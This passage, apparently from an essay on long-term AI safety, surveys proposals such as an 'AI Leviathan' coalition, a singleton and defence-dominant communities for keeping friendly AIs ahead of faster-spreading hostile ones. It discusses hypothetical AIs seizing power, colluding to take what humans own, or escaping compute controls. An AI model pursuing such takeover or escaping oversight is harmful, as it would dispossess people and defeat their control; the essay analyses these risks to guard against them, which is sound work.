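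Copying themselves perfectly would not protect friendly AIs from rivals that spread faster. Friendliness can last without human support only if no hostile agents remain or something removes their advantage.

### AIs that restrain each other

Hendrycks suggests that AIs themselves could do this by forming an *AI Leviathan*, a coalition that stops any member or outsider from seizing control. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, but the idea rests on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the group. Humans, however, can band together against a would-be tyrant, and weapons let a weak person resist a strong one. Boehm calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.

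In the model, the coalition would take over the human role of rewarding and sanctioning agents. This could keep friendly agents ahead even if no agents depended on people, as long as the agents being judged depended enough on the coalition. The arrangement is Brin's system of mutual watchfulness without humans providing the rewards, and it has the same problem, which is that punishing others uses resources that free riders keep for themselves.

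A coalition can't restrain an AI that is stronger than all the others combined. In practice the coalition needs a wider margin, because some AIs may not join. An AI with 40% of the world's computing power can still win against the other 60% if AIs holding more than 20% stay out. Hendrycks warns that power often becomes highly concentrated, and that weapons may not even out differences in power between AIs that are very hard to destroy.

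The coalition must also care about humans, since AIs at peace with each other could still agree to take everything people own. Hendrycks wants humans to belong to the Leviathan and AIs to remain in a kind of symbiosis with them. He compares this to corals and the algae that live inside them. The algae give the corals as much as 90% of the organic material they make and get shelter and nutrients in return. One way to create such a bond would be to design AIs that work properly only if humans are doing well.

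Hendrycks calls this bond an artificial imposition and expects evolution to bypass it eventually, because an AI without it would be more efficient. He still thinks it could help in the short term, but it would have to be part of the technology from the start, along with secure ways for AIs with different goals to cooperate openly. Engineers designed the early internet without much thought for security, for example, and decades of patches have not fully fixed it.

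### Setting the terms of competition

A more drastic solution is to end uncontrolled competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2004 that a *singleton* could direct evolution by deciding which ways of life should prosper. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a dominant AI. It could, for instance, tax agents that did nothing but multiply and support those with values worth keeping.

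Assadi explores what might happen without one. In an *evolutionary future*, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were often sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farming societies tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

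Assadi identifies three ways to prevent such a future: a world government that bans advantageous but harmful practices, strong coordination between several powers, and a strong advantage for defence. Suppose competition decides the outcome whenever all three are absent. Then someone who gives world government a 50% chance, coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) or more.

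A government or treaty would keep the dependence share high by controlling chips and energy everywhere. If 5% of the world's computing power lay outside the agreement and grew 10% faster per round than the rest, it would equal the computing power inside after about 31 rounds. So inspectors would need to know where the chips were and be able to shut down unauthorised ones before AIs could make their own. Rival states would also need ways to verify each other's conduct and make promises they couldn't easily break. Assadi thinks advanced lie detection might help.

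The rulers would also have to be trustworthy. Whoever decides which AIs may multiply could select for obedience to the government, and there would be no competitors to correct a mistake. If the singleton were an AI, people would need to be sure of its motives before giving it power, which is the problem selection was supposed to solve. Assadi accepts that attempts to prevent an evolutionary future may fail or create serious dangers.

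### Defence without dominance

People would have to do less if defense had the advantage, because friendly AIs would not have to outnumber hostile ones. If holding on to resources were much easier than seizing them, a community of humans and friendly AIs could live as it wished while others grew faster. Its share of the world's resources would shrink, but it could keep everything it had.

How long a defence protects the community depends on how large an attacker it can withstand. In the earlier example, an AI that spends part of its income on helping people grows by a factor of 1.8 each round, while its rival doubles. If they start out equal, the rival has ten times as many resources after about 22 rounds. A defence that works against attackers ten times as large therefore lasts about 22 rounds, and one that works against attackers a hundred times as large lasts about 44. To be safe indefinitely,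 the community would need a defence that no amount of extra resources could overcome, or a natural limit on its rivals' growth.

Before AIs became independent, the community would also have to own enough land, energy, chips and repair capacity to support itself without trading with anyone hostile. It would need secure software as well, because physical defenses are of little use if an attacker can take over the AIs guarding the community.
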